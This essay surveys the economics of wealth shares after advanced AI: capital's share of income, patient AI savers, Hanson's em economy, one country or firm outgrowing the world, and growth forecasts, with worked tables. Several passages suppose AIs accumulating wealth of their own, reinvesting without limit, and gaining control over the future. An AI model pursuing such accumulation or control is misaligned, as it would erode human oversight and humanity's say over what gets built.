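People who start with nothing could also save if they had some income. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year and a thousandfold return on investment in the first year. Someone who invests half the money has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. Charity could fund such an income without taxes. But people born a few years later would have missed the period of fastest growth, so the largest gap might be between generations. They would start with nothing unless somebody gave them a share, even if the proportions among existing owners never changed.

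### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps from 30 percent to 70 percent, but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. Albrecht argues that as long as people can still do something useful, labour's share can vanish only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on an additional machine would have to exceed depreciation plus the reward that savers require for waiting, however many machines already existed.

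Rapid progress makes it harder to keep accumulating capital because it makes existing machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year. If savers also require a 3 percent return for waiting, new machines have to keep earning 33 percent a year indefinitely. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push the return below that level, and accumulation would stop. Albrecht therefore calls a future with no labour share a knife-edge.

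The term "knife-edge" seems too strong. In the simple model, capital grows without limit if A is greater than depreciation plus impatience, and a range of values satisfies that condition. With Albrecht's figures, A could be 40 percent or 400 percent. Albrecht is right that the condition has to hold at every scale, but an economy might grow enormously before land or energy limited it.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. Trammell's follow-up essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labour's share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners collect most of the income, just as non-Italians together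 earn far more than Italians. Human work need not become worthless for this to happen, because a worker who is perfectly interchangeable with a robot can still earn what the robot rents for.

Albrecht's objection matters less for wealth than for income. If accumulation does stop, the economy ends up much like the one in Becker's model, where the most patient household owns all the capital and everybody else lives on wages.

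Obsolescence may be a greater danger to existing owners than the simple model suggests. Investors who see it coming can charge higher rents to cover the loss. But if a new design unexpectedly makes old machines worthless, their owners bear the loss, and the profits from the new design may go to someone else.

### Whether the owners stay human

The arithmetic in the simple model is the same whether K belongs to people, charitable foundations or AIs, so it shows that owners can keep pace but not that the owners will be human. Mowshowitz found this gap in Trammell and Patel's argument. Jan Kulveit made the same objection in a comment under their essay, arguing that the human share of capital would more likely fall to roughly zero.

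Kulveit expanded on this in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), asking economists to state whether AIs own capital in their models and how they treat spending by AIs. If an analysis relies on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions would hold at around one in a hundred.

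Trammell and Patel can answer that they were exploring what follows if Piketty's model comes true, and they said they would not try to account for every other effect of AI. The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent, since a world that reliably protects property probably has working courts and governments too. And if property is secure by assumption, several of Kulveit's doubts no longer apply. But secure property does not prevent AIs from acquiring wealth of their own. Trammell and Patel give no argument that AIs won't do this, although their conclusion that nearly everything will go to the heirs of today's rich depends on that assumption.

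### If AIs are the most patient savers

Loyal AI advisers could earn people the same returns as AIs that own wealth themselves, but they couldn't make people want to spend less.

Some AIs might want little except to grow. In the June 2026 conversation *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel argued that selection would favour the AIs, or the firms using them, that reinvest the most, because those grow fastest and become most common. Patel's extreme example was a spacecraft that turns each solar system it reaches into more copies of itself. Imas replied that people usually reach a point where they have enough, and that the great industrialists used their fortunes to build libraries. Patel thought they did so because they were going to die. Trammell added that some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but their heirs squandered the money or their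 foundations spent it. An AI that doesn't die would not have to pass its wealth on to heirs.

Suppose AIs own one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and reinvest all their returns, while people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth then grows by 3 percent a year, and AIs own half of all wealth after about 300 years. Faster economic growth would not make this happen sooner unless it led people to spend a larger fraction of their wealth.

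People could keep their share exactly constant against such AIs only by spending nothing. But they could keep most of it and still live increasingly well if their spending grew more slowly than their wealth. Suppose people earn 30 percent a year, begin by spending 1 percent of their wealth, and increase that spending by 20 percent a year. The fraction of their wealth that they spend shrinks toward zero. Their wealth relative to that of an AI that spends nothing falls by at most a tenth, no matter how long the process lasts.

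So human wealth need not dwindle to nothing even if AIs are perfectly patient. But some people would have to keep reinvesting fortunes far larger than they could use, and Trammell points out that people whose wants are soon satisfied have less reason to save. Those who kept pace would probably have ambitions as large as the AIs'. They might want political or religious influence, or they might be utilitarians who hope to use the energy of the stars to create vast numbers of happy beings.

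## The view that a tiny share can still leave people rich

A person's wealth is their share of the world's wealth multiplied by the total. If their share falls to a thousandth of what it was while the total grows a millionfold, they end up a thousand times richer. Several writers therefore accept that the human share may shrink but deny that this would make people worse off.

If machines in space one day captured all of the Sun's output and humanity owned only a billionth of it, that share would be about 3.86 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 19,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts humanity uses now. Split evenly among eight billion people, it would come to 48 megawatts each, compared with about 2.5 kilowatts today. This share is also more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people would have to use most of it elsewhere to avoid overheating the planet.

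In this example, humanity owns the energy itself. People who owned houses or cash instead would have to buy energy, and how much they got would depend on the price. Even 48 megawatts each would give people no say over how the rest of the Sun's output is used. The case for not worrying about shares is much stronger on whether people would be well off than on whether they would decide the future.

### Retirees in an economy that doubles every month

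Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by ems, computer models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to do those people's jobs. AI has since advanced without brain scans, but much of Hanson's economics applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply. In the book, copying pushes wages down to about what it costs to run an em. Humans can't live on that, so most live in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages before this happens.

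The em economy might double every month or so, or even faster, according to the book's *Introduction*. Hanson expects humans' share of wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast. For example, suppose humans own everything at first, and their wealth doubles every two months while the economy doubles every month. After two years, humans are about 4,000 times richer and own about 0.02% of all wealth.

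Hanson based the growth estimate partly on 3D printers. Some can make about half of their own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson also noted that farming and then industry each greatly sped up growth, and that another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. The economist Bryan Caplan rejected both arguments in Econlib (2016), saying that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow real factories down. Caplan added in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, that the world economy would never double in even a year. If Caplan is right, people would get rich more slowly than Hanson expects, but they would probably lose their share of wealth more slowly too.

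Caplan still thought that humans in Hanson's scenario would be immensely prosperous as long as the ems didn't rob or kill them, which secure property rights would prevent. He also objected to Hanson's description of them as "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, Caplan argued, we would think of them as fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. But Hanson expects the human share to fall. Humans who owned one four-thousandth of everything could still be fabulously wealthy, but they would hardly be in charge. Even a large holding may not bring much control. When a commenter suggested that humans would control the ems from the start, Hanson asked in reply how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

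In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan quotes Hanson's prediction that the few future humans who aren't robots may keep a high standard of living, while most creatures descended from us live near subsistence. Hanson thinks the ems would mostly find their lives worth living, with little physical pain and spectacular virtual worlds. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious at all. If they are conscious and Hanson is too optimistic about their lives, the comfortable humans would be a tiny minority in a miserable world.

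### Living on a little capital

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a similar case without brain emulations. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett had already discussed how AI might push pay below what people need to survive. *Life after work* accepts that wages will probably collapse, but points out that people can also live on investments, rent and government payments.

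Barnett and colleagues compare this change to the end of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play. The comparison is encouraging, but those children had parents who earned money and wanted to spend it on them, and an adult without wages or property needs someone else to provide that support.

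Their other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, thousands of robots might similarly work for each human. But Qatar's state reserves most welfare benefits for citizens, and being a small part of the workforce is different from owning a small part of the wealth.

The essay's most generous figures also depend on taxes. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. Without taxes, people would have to live on their own property or on gifts. Barnett and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement, but acknowledge that people with almost none might starve without help. In the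 earlier example, with a 30 percent return and a $20,000 cost of living, the capital needed was about $67,000, which many people don't have.

Past growth has made some people far richer than others. By one rough reading of the World Inequality Database, the average wealth of the richest 1 percent of Americans rose from $590,000 in 1820 to $13.5 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the average for the poorest fifth of Indians roughly quadrupled, from $58 to $228, but that didn't make them rich.

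Private charity could help people who own nothing. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, in Astral Codex Ten, half-jokingly describes the worst case under a future oligarchy of AI owners. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so an ordinary person might end up with only a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The numbers make sense because a tenth of such a fortune would be enormous. Still, people who depend on a pledge have no property right to enforce if the donor backs out.

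### Aristocrats who gained from industry

Barnett goes further in a comment on Beren Millidge's essay. Barnett agrees that the human share will probably shrink, even under strict regulation, but doubts that this would be bad if it happened peacefully.

Part of the argument is about self-interest. Eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to hold back the Industrial Revolution, and might have stayed dominant for a few more decades. But what was good for each aristocrat often differed from what would have preserved the aristocracy. Many gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. An aristocrat's great-grandchildren might have owned a smaller part of the country and still been better off, with railways and anaesthetics. Barnett thinks people today could gain from AI in the same way while humanity as a group becomes less dominant.

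This is a good reply to the assumption that a falling share must hurt the people who hold it, but it is less reassuring about their descendants. An aristocratic family that lost its money could send its children out to work, which wouldn't help much under full automation. The aristocrats who gained also started with a good deal of property, and many people today have little or none.

Barnett also makes a moral argument, suggesting that sophisticated AIs may deserve control over the future just as human children do, and that people might eventually upload their minds and join them. People with strong loyalty to the human species will naturally dislike seeing its share shrink, and Barnett acknowledges that the argument is extremely unpopular. But Barnett suspects that aristocrats would have found the equivalent view just as objectionable.

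One reader called this "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and argued that if people can learn to welcome AI rule by changing their values, they could learn to welcome anything. That isn't quite fair to Barnett, who argues that AIs may deserve moral concern because of what they are, not because they win. But the argument does require AIs whose lives have value. If most of the world's wealth went to machines that felt nothing, their gains could not make up for human losses. The same reader also raised the more practical problem that people may include AIs in their circle of moral concern without AIs doing the same for them.

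### When rent rises with the economy

How rich people become also depends on what they need to buy. A commenter under Caplan's review for Econlib estimated that world output per person is now about 5.5 times the cost of a minimal healthy diet. Suppose that ratio rises to between 40 and 50 over a century, while a robot butler comes to cost no more than a washing machine. People could then buy only about eight times as much food, but their power to buy robot butlers would have grown much more. Someone who mainly needs land could be poorer.

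A renter with $1 million in savings might pay $20,000 in rent at the start of the first year. The remaining savings earn 20 percent a year, rent rises by 25 percent a year, as fast as the economy, and everything else is practically free. The savings grow for 23 years to about $16.7 million, then shrink as the rent uses them up. After 27 years, the renter has $4.8 million and owes $8.3 million in rent for the next year.

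A neighbour who starts with the same savings and also owns a home has $137 million by then. Relative to the economy, the neighbour's savings are worth a third of what they were at the start. But the neighbour can buy far more of everything that has become cheap and doesn't have to bid for a place to live, so the loss of share matters mainly if they want to move.

Larger savings would only postpone the renter's problem, because rents grow faster than the savings do. With $10 million, the renter could pay for about 75 years. But if the savings earned 30 percent a year, $520,000 would cover the rent forever, no matter how rich other people became. The price objection therefore applies mainly to people who can't earn the returns that others get.

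Rents might rise more slowly than the economy in some places. In Hanson's scenario, ems crowd into a few cities and humans live far from them. Trammell likewise doubts that the very rich will compete for ordinary houses. Energy could be a bigger problem, because machines can use electricity almost anywhere, and a wheat field could hold solar panels instead. Even an em that can barely afford to exist may outbid a retired human for electricity, because the em's work pays for it.

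But human needs are small compared with the energy in these scenarios. Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. If they grew all their food under lamps and 99 percent of the electricity went to waste, they would need about 80 terawatts. A billionth of the Sun's output, the share in the earlier example, is about 5,000 times as much. People who owned even a small share of that energy would be safe from rising food prices, while people who had only cash might not be.

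One remedy is to own the things whose prices are likely to rise, or to have an income tied to them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments manage the arrival of superintelligence, citizens receive such an income as a dividend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the dividend is tied to computing power because most other goods become extremely cheap. It grows from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A government dividend probably needs taxes, but private owners could get similar protection by buying a home, some computers and a source of power while they can still afford them.

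### Having a say over what gets built

Even if growth makes everybody richer, it can't give everybody more influence over the same decision. If a galaxy goes to the highest bidder and every bidder becomes a thousand times richer, the same bidder still wins. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that people may still live comfortably after strong AI, but argues that people, at least those without money, will have much less power to affect the world, and that few will rise far above their starting position.

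Most individuals may lose little influence as the human share of wealth shrinks. An equal share of the world's wealth today would be about one eight-billionth, and few people expect their savings to affect the course of civilisation. Humanity as a whole has much more influence to lose, since for now people make practically all the decisions about what gets built, and they could collectively stop deciding where the future goes.

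A tiny share could still let people decide a great deal about their own surroundings. If a claim on sunlight cost the same everywhere, humans who owned a billionth of the Sun's output could own all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and still have more than half their holding left. They could keep the forests and build whatever cities they liked, but they would have no say over the other 99.9999999 percent. Sunlight on Earth might cost more than sunlight elsewhere, because it is near land, water and factories.

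Owning the Earth would not determine who governed it. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic, citing research that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote and noting that rich people have failed to get rid of progressive taxes. That evidence comes from countries where most voters work and governments depend on them, so it may not apply well to a world in which neither is true.

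Whether losing influence matters depends on what a person wants. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing for himself and his loved ones, even if other people owned galaxies. He cites a review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. But he would accept this only if politics were stable, and he takes seriously the worry that enough wealth soon becomes power.

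A person who cares about what the universe contains has more reason to object. One commenter imagined twenty people owning 99 percent of the universe and using it in ways that did little for anyone else. The rest of civilisation would be only 1 percent as large as it could have been, even if everyone in it were rich. Barnett could answer that AI owners might create something just as valuable. They might, but being rich would not give humans the power to ensure it.

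Alexander argues that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to change the world. Alexander would therefore rather people try to improve the future than accumulate more wealth for themselves.

### If more wealth buys a longer life

Extra wealth usually matters less as people get richer. A second mansion adds less to someone's life than the first. If this were true of everything, a person with one galaxy might live nearly as well as a person with a thousand.

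Length of life could be an exception. In July 2026, a critic of *AI 2040* objected on LessWrong to the scenario's epilogue, in which people trade claims to space and old fortunes turn into permanent cosmic ones. Living and thinking use up negentropy, the capacity to do useful work, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. If medicine has ended ageing and each year of thought needs a certain amount of energy, a thousand times the resources can sustain roughly a thousand times as many years. The critic concluded that the owner of one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

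Even a tiny share could last a very long time. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years. If humanity owned a billionth of its output, could store the energy perfectly and didn't grow in number, it would have enough for about 100 trillion years at today's rate of use. Many people would be happy with that, and might not think a thousand times as long was a thousand times better. But the critic is right that a longer life doesn't obviously bring diminishing returns, as a second mansion does. Another commenter argued that people who reached the end after 100 billion years, when they could have had 10 trillion, would feel just as unfairly treated as someone who freezes because somebody else has all the firewood.

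This objection does not show that relative wealth matters for its own sake. Someone who lives for 100 billion years loses nothing merely because a neighbour lives longer, but they do miss the extra life that more energy would have given them. When the total amount of energy is fixed, a person can get more only by having a larger share, so the difference between absolute and relative wealth disappears.

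The same reasoning limits the case for not worrying about shares. People can grow richer while their share shrinks only as long as the total grows faster than the share falls. Hanson's *Introduction* points out that the universe is bounded and must eventually limit growth. If the human share kept falling by 1 percent a year after growth stopped, human wealth would halve about every 70 years. If humanity started with a billionth of the Sun's output, 19,000 times what it uses now, it would be back to today's level in about a thousand years.

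## How fast a holding loses relative value

When the economy is growing quickly, a holding's share can shrink much faster than 1 percent a year. The rate depends on how much faster the economy grows than the holding.

Let the world's wealth grow at a rate g and one holding at a rate h, both compounded continuously. After t years, the world's wealth is e^(gt) times what it was, and the holding is e^(ht) times what it was. Dividing the second by the first gives the holding's share, where s₀ is the share it started with:

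s(t) = s₀ × e^(−(g − h)t)

The share halves every ln 2 / (g − h) years. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a gap of one percentage point halves the share in 69 years, and a gap of ten points halves it in about seven.

For a fixed endowment whose price doesn't change, h is zero. If wealth grows in step with output, the endowment's share of wealth halves each time the economy doubles. The share falls to 1 percent of its starting value after about 6.6 doublings and to a millionth after about 20.

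| Holding | Economy doubles every | Share falls to 1% of its start after | Share falls to a millionth after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed endowment | 20 years | 133 years | 399 years |
| Fixed endowment | year | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| Fixed endowment | month | 6.6 months | 20 months |
| Grows 5% a year | year | 7.2 years | 21 years |
| Earns the market return, but its owner spends 5% of wealth a year more than others | any period | 92 years | 276 years |

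A holding that earns 5 percent a year gains relative value in an economy that doubles every 20 years, because that economy grows by only about 3.5 percent a year. In an economy that doubles every year, the same return delays the holding's fall to 1 percent of its starting relative value by about six months.

Savers probably wouldn't accept 5 percent for long. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the interest rate has to equal the return on capital, so new loans would pay far more. Savers who bought 30-year bonds or fixed annuities before growth took off would be stuck with 5 percent, and their borrowers would gain what these savers lost.

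The overspending owner in the last row loses half their share every 14 years, however fast the economy grows. If the economy doubled every year, a homeowner would have less than a ten-thousandth of their original share after 14 years.

Land may not belong in the first three rows. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines do all the work but production still needs land. The amount of land is fixed, but rents rise as fast as output, so landowners always receive 5 percent of income. If machines and land are harder to substitute for each other than in this economy, land's share of income eventually rises towards 100 percent, though ordinary house plots might gain much less.

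### What newcomers take from each doubling

Leakage reduces a share differently, because newcomers take a fraction of the growth. Suppose old owners hold all the world's capital, worth 100, and it doubles. If newcomers take 10 percent of the gain, the old owners have 190 out of 200, or 95 percent. In the next doubling, everyone's capital doubles, including the newcomers', but 10 percent of the old owners' gain again goes to newcomers. The old owners now have 361 out of 400, or about 90 percent. In general, if a fraction L of the old owners' gains leaks, each doubling multiplies their share by 1 − L/2.

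How much holders ultimately keep depends on the number of doublings. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and the Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much, so about 44 doublings separate the two. The first 13 would bring energy use up to all the sunlight the Earth catches. Trammell and Korinek similarly put present use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. The other 31 doublings would need collectors in space.

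| Fraction of gains that leaks | Old owners' share after 44 doublings | The same, if newcomers take their cut continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 3 millionths | a quarter of a millionth |

The last column is lower because money that leaks early in a doubling earns nothing for the old owners during the rest of it. Their wealth then grows at (1 − L) times the economy's rate, so that rate is h in the decay formula.

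This quantifies Millidge's argument that even a small loss to newcomers matters if growth continues. If newcomers take 1 percent of new growth, the loss compounds, but growth reaches the limit of the solar system's sunlight before existing owners lose much of their share. To keep half their share through all 44 doublings, existing owners would have to limit the loss to about 3 percent of new growth, or a little over 2 percent if it is continuous. Millidge guesses that they capture less than half of the value from new growth today. If that stayed true, they would end up with at most a few millionths of their original share. The size of the loss therefore matters a great deal, and present dilution rates give some evidence about it.

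The leak could be large while new kinds of companies are forming and small once growth consists mostly of building more of the same solar collectors. But the same leak reduces old owners' share by the same proportion whether it occurs in an early doubling or a late one. If half the gains leaked during each of the first ten doublings and 1 percent during each of the remaining 34, old owners would finish with less than 5 percent of their original share.

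Faster growth makes leakage happen sooner but doesn't change the final loss. It does reduce the loss from overspending, which depends on the number of years. If each of the 44 doublings took a year, an owner who overspent by 5 percent a year would finish with 11 percent of their original share, about the same as after a 10 percent leak. If each doubling took a month, the overspender would finish with 83 percent, while the loss from the leak would be the same as before.

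Energy is only a proxy for wealth. Better technology can make a watt more valuable, so wealth might double more than 44 times before people use all the Sun's output. Energy could also become so abundant that an extra watt is worth very little, in which case wealth would double fewer times. Other stars would allow further growth, though the distances between them would make it slow.

Whatever the right number is, growth eventually ends, and then there are no gains to leak. A fixed endowment also stops losing share at that point, and only the overspender continues to fall behind. If growth ended after 44 doublings, the endowment would keep about one 18-trillionth of its original share.

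### When growth keeps speeding up

Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If they instead follow the same path of accelerating growth, the one further along grows faster, so their relative size changes. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that build other robots while their designs improve, so that the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

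In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson considers two countries that produce 60 and 40 percent of their combined output. The leader's economy is 50 percent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent a year. Both then follow the same accelerating path, with the smaller country always 14 years behind. By the time output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the smaller country's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

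The smaller country doesn't get poorer. It reaches each level of output 14 years after the leader. If output keeps doubling every two years, the ratio stays at 128 to 1, because it rises only while growth is speeding up. If growth ends because technology reaches its limits, the smaller country catches up, unless the leader has used its lead to claim resources in space.

Davidson's example assumes that the two countries neither trade nor learn from each other. Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to produce more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the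 Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the United States to about 72 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A leader would also lose output if it stopped trading, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson answers that the loss may be brief. If breaking off trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with most of the world's output would still have most of it, and could recover within a few rapid doublings. It might not have to stop trading at all, since the threat would help it get better terms.

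Copying is a more serious difficulty for a leader, because other countries can buy its robots and take them apart instead of discovering the technology themselves. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had invented. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from selling profitably abroad. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made this effort, and is unsure whether it would. But copying takes time. If economies double every few months and a rival needs a year to copy a machine, the copy may come too late, after several doublings.

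Members of a winning bloc also have a reason to hesitate. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could cut off the other 49 and outgrow them. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against anyone doing it, although a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together.

Within one market, a dollar in an index fund grows equally fast whoever owns it, apart from the better terms large investors can get, so a small investor doesn't face the same problem as a small country. Someone in the 40 percent country could keep pace by buying shares in the leader's companies, if the leader allowed it. By the same reasoning, AI owners would need more than half of the world's output before they could outgrow humans simply by refusing to trade with them.

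A single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, but it would have to grow very fast. Davidson imagines an AI company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. If its capital doubled every year instead, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all cognitive work, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Davidson considers this route unlikely, but later added that it becomes more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly.

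### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

The times in the first table range from months to centuries, so it matters a lot which row is realistic. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all its workers but technology otherwise stood still. The American government publishes data on the equipment that each of 402 industries holds and on what they buy from one another. For example, steel mills buy machinery, and machinery plants buy steel. Binder adds to these data the robots and computing power needed to replace the workers, then uses John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which the whole system can reproduce itself.

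With robots to staff new factories, output doubles about once a year if owners reinvest all of it, or every 20 months if they reinvest half. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. The robots needn't be expensive. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

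Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the estimate under different assumptions. With factories running day and night, as in wartime, output doubles in just under 11 months. If robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the doubling time rises to 18 months. With the original robot costs but more expensive mining and energy, and with time allowed for construction, it is 14 months. If owners also consume as much as a standard model of saving predicts, it rises to about 26 months. In every case, growth remains far faster than it is today.

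The first doubling would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and too little of the machinery needed to build them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that self-replicating robots might at first take about a year to double in number, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

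Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, because machines that make more machines would make most goods far cheaper. If the number of robots doubles while the price of each one halves, their total value stays the same, and a house loses no share of wealth to them. The house's share may therefore take longer to halve than physical output takes to double.

Other estimates of growth after full automation are somewhat lower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios, including one by Korinek and Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and growth settles at 18 percent a year. In Trammell and Korinek's economy with land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that can't accumulate. Before automation, those inputs are everything except capital and receive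 about two-thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent. After automation, only land can't accumulate, and it receives 5 percent of income, so the same progress produces growth of 20 percent.

If AI also automates research, growth might keep accelerating. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, or infinitely fast growth, within six years. A real economy would reach some physical limit first.

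### Why many economists expect much less

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Growth didn't speed up as computers improved. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains this with "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else because production can't do without them. For example, somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

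Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify this idea. In their model, extra output from one task does little to make up for a shortage of another's. If machines could do an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If machines could do an unlimited amount of 95 percent of all tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

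Binder answers part of this well. The 3.6-fold figure assumes that the output of the remaining tasks stays constant, but people whose jobs disappeared could move into those tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks too. A 20-fold increase would reduce a fixed endowment to 5 percent of its original share. Retraining everybody to wire houses or care for dementia patients would take time, though, and growth would still eventually slow if some tasks could never be automated.

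In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues as it has across American business. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

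Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that this can produce explosive growth in a textbook model. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and firms to find customers for all the extra output. Moll and Imas think AI would also have to automate research, without causing cyberattacks that destroy much of the value it creates. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

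They also recommend thinking about how rich people would become before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year is much slower than a yearly doubling, but it still makes an economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. A homeowner whose house kept the same price over a 30-year mortgage would end up with 1 percent of their original share.

Economists as a group are more cautious still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, completed in February 2026. Asked about a world in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than humans, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. Economists pointed to ageing populations,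 the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades that passed before earlier technologies raised productivity. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. In the survey's working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

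A forecast of 3.5 percent growth is hard to reconcile with Binder's calculation if robots can do all the work of building robots. Binder argues in a technical essay that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. Jones and Tonetti's model supports that reading, because its growth rate explodes once machines can do every task. The word "nearly" in the survey question may therefore explain much of the gap between the forecast and Binder's calculation. Delays in building and adopting robots are a good reason to expect slow growth in the 2030s, but a weaker reason to expect it permanently.

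Growth projections can also differ within one model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three paths for the years to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and people still do the rest, yet growth reaches 15 percent.

The next table shows how long a fixed endowment would take to fall to 1 percent of its original share if growth stayed at the rates in some of these forecasts. The last two rows use physical output as a measure of wealth, which probably makes their times too short.

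| Forecast | Growth | Time to fall to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends continue to 2075 | 2.5% a year | 187 years |
| Median economist in the survey, rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year | 134 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% a year | 94–117 years |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | 18% a year | 28 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | at least 30% a year | at most 18 years |
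| Binder, half of output reinvested | doubles every 20 months | 11 years |
| Binder, all output reinvested | doubles every year | 6.6 years |

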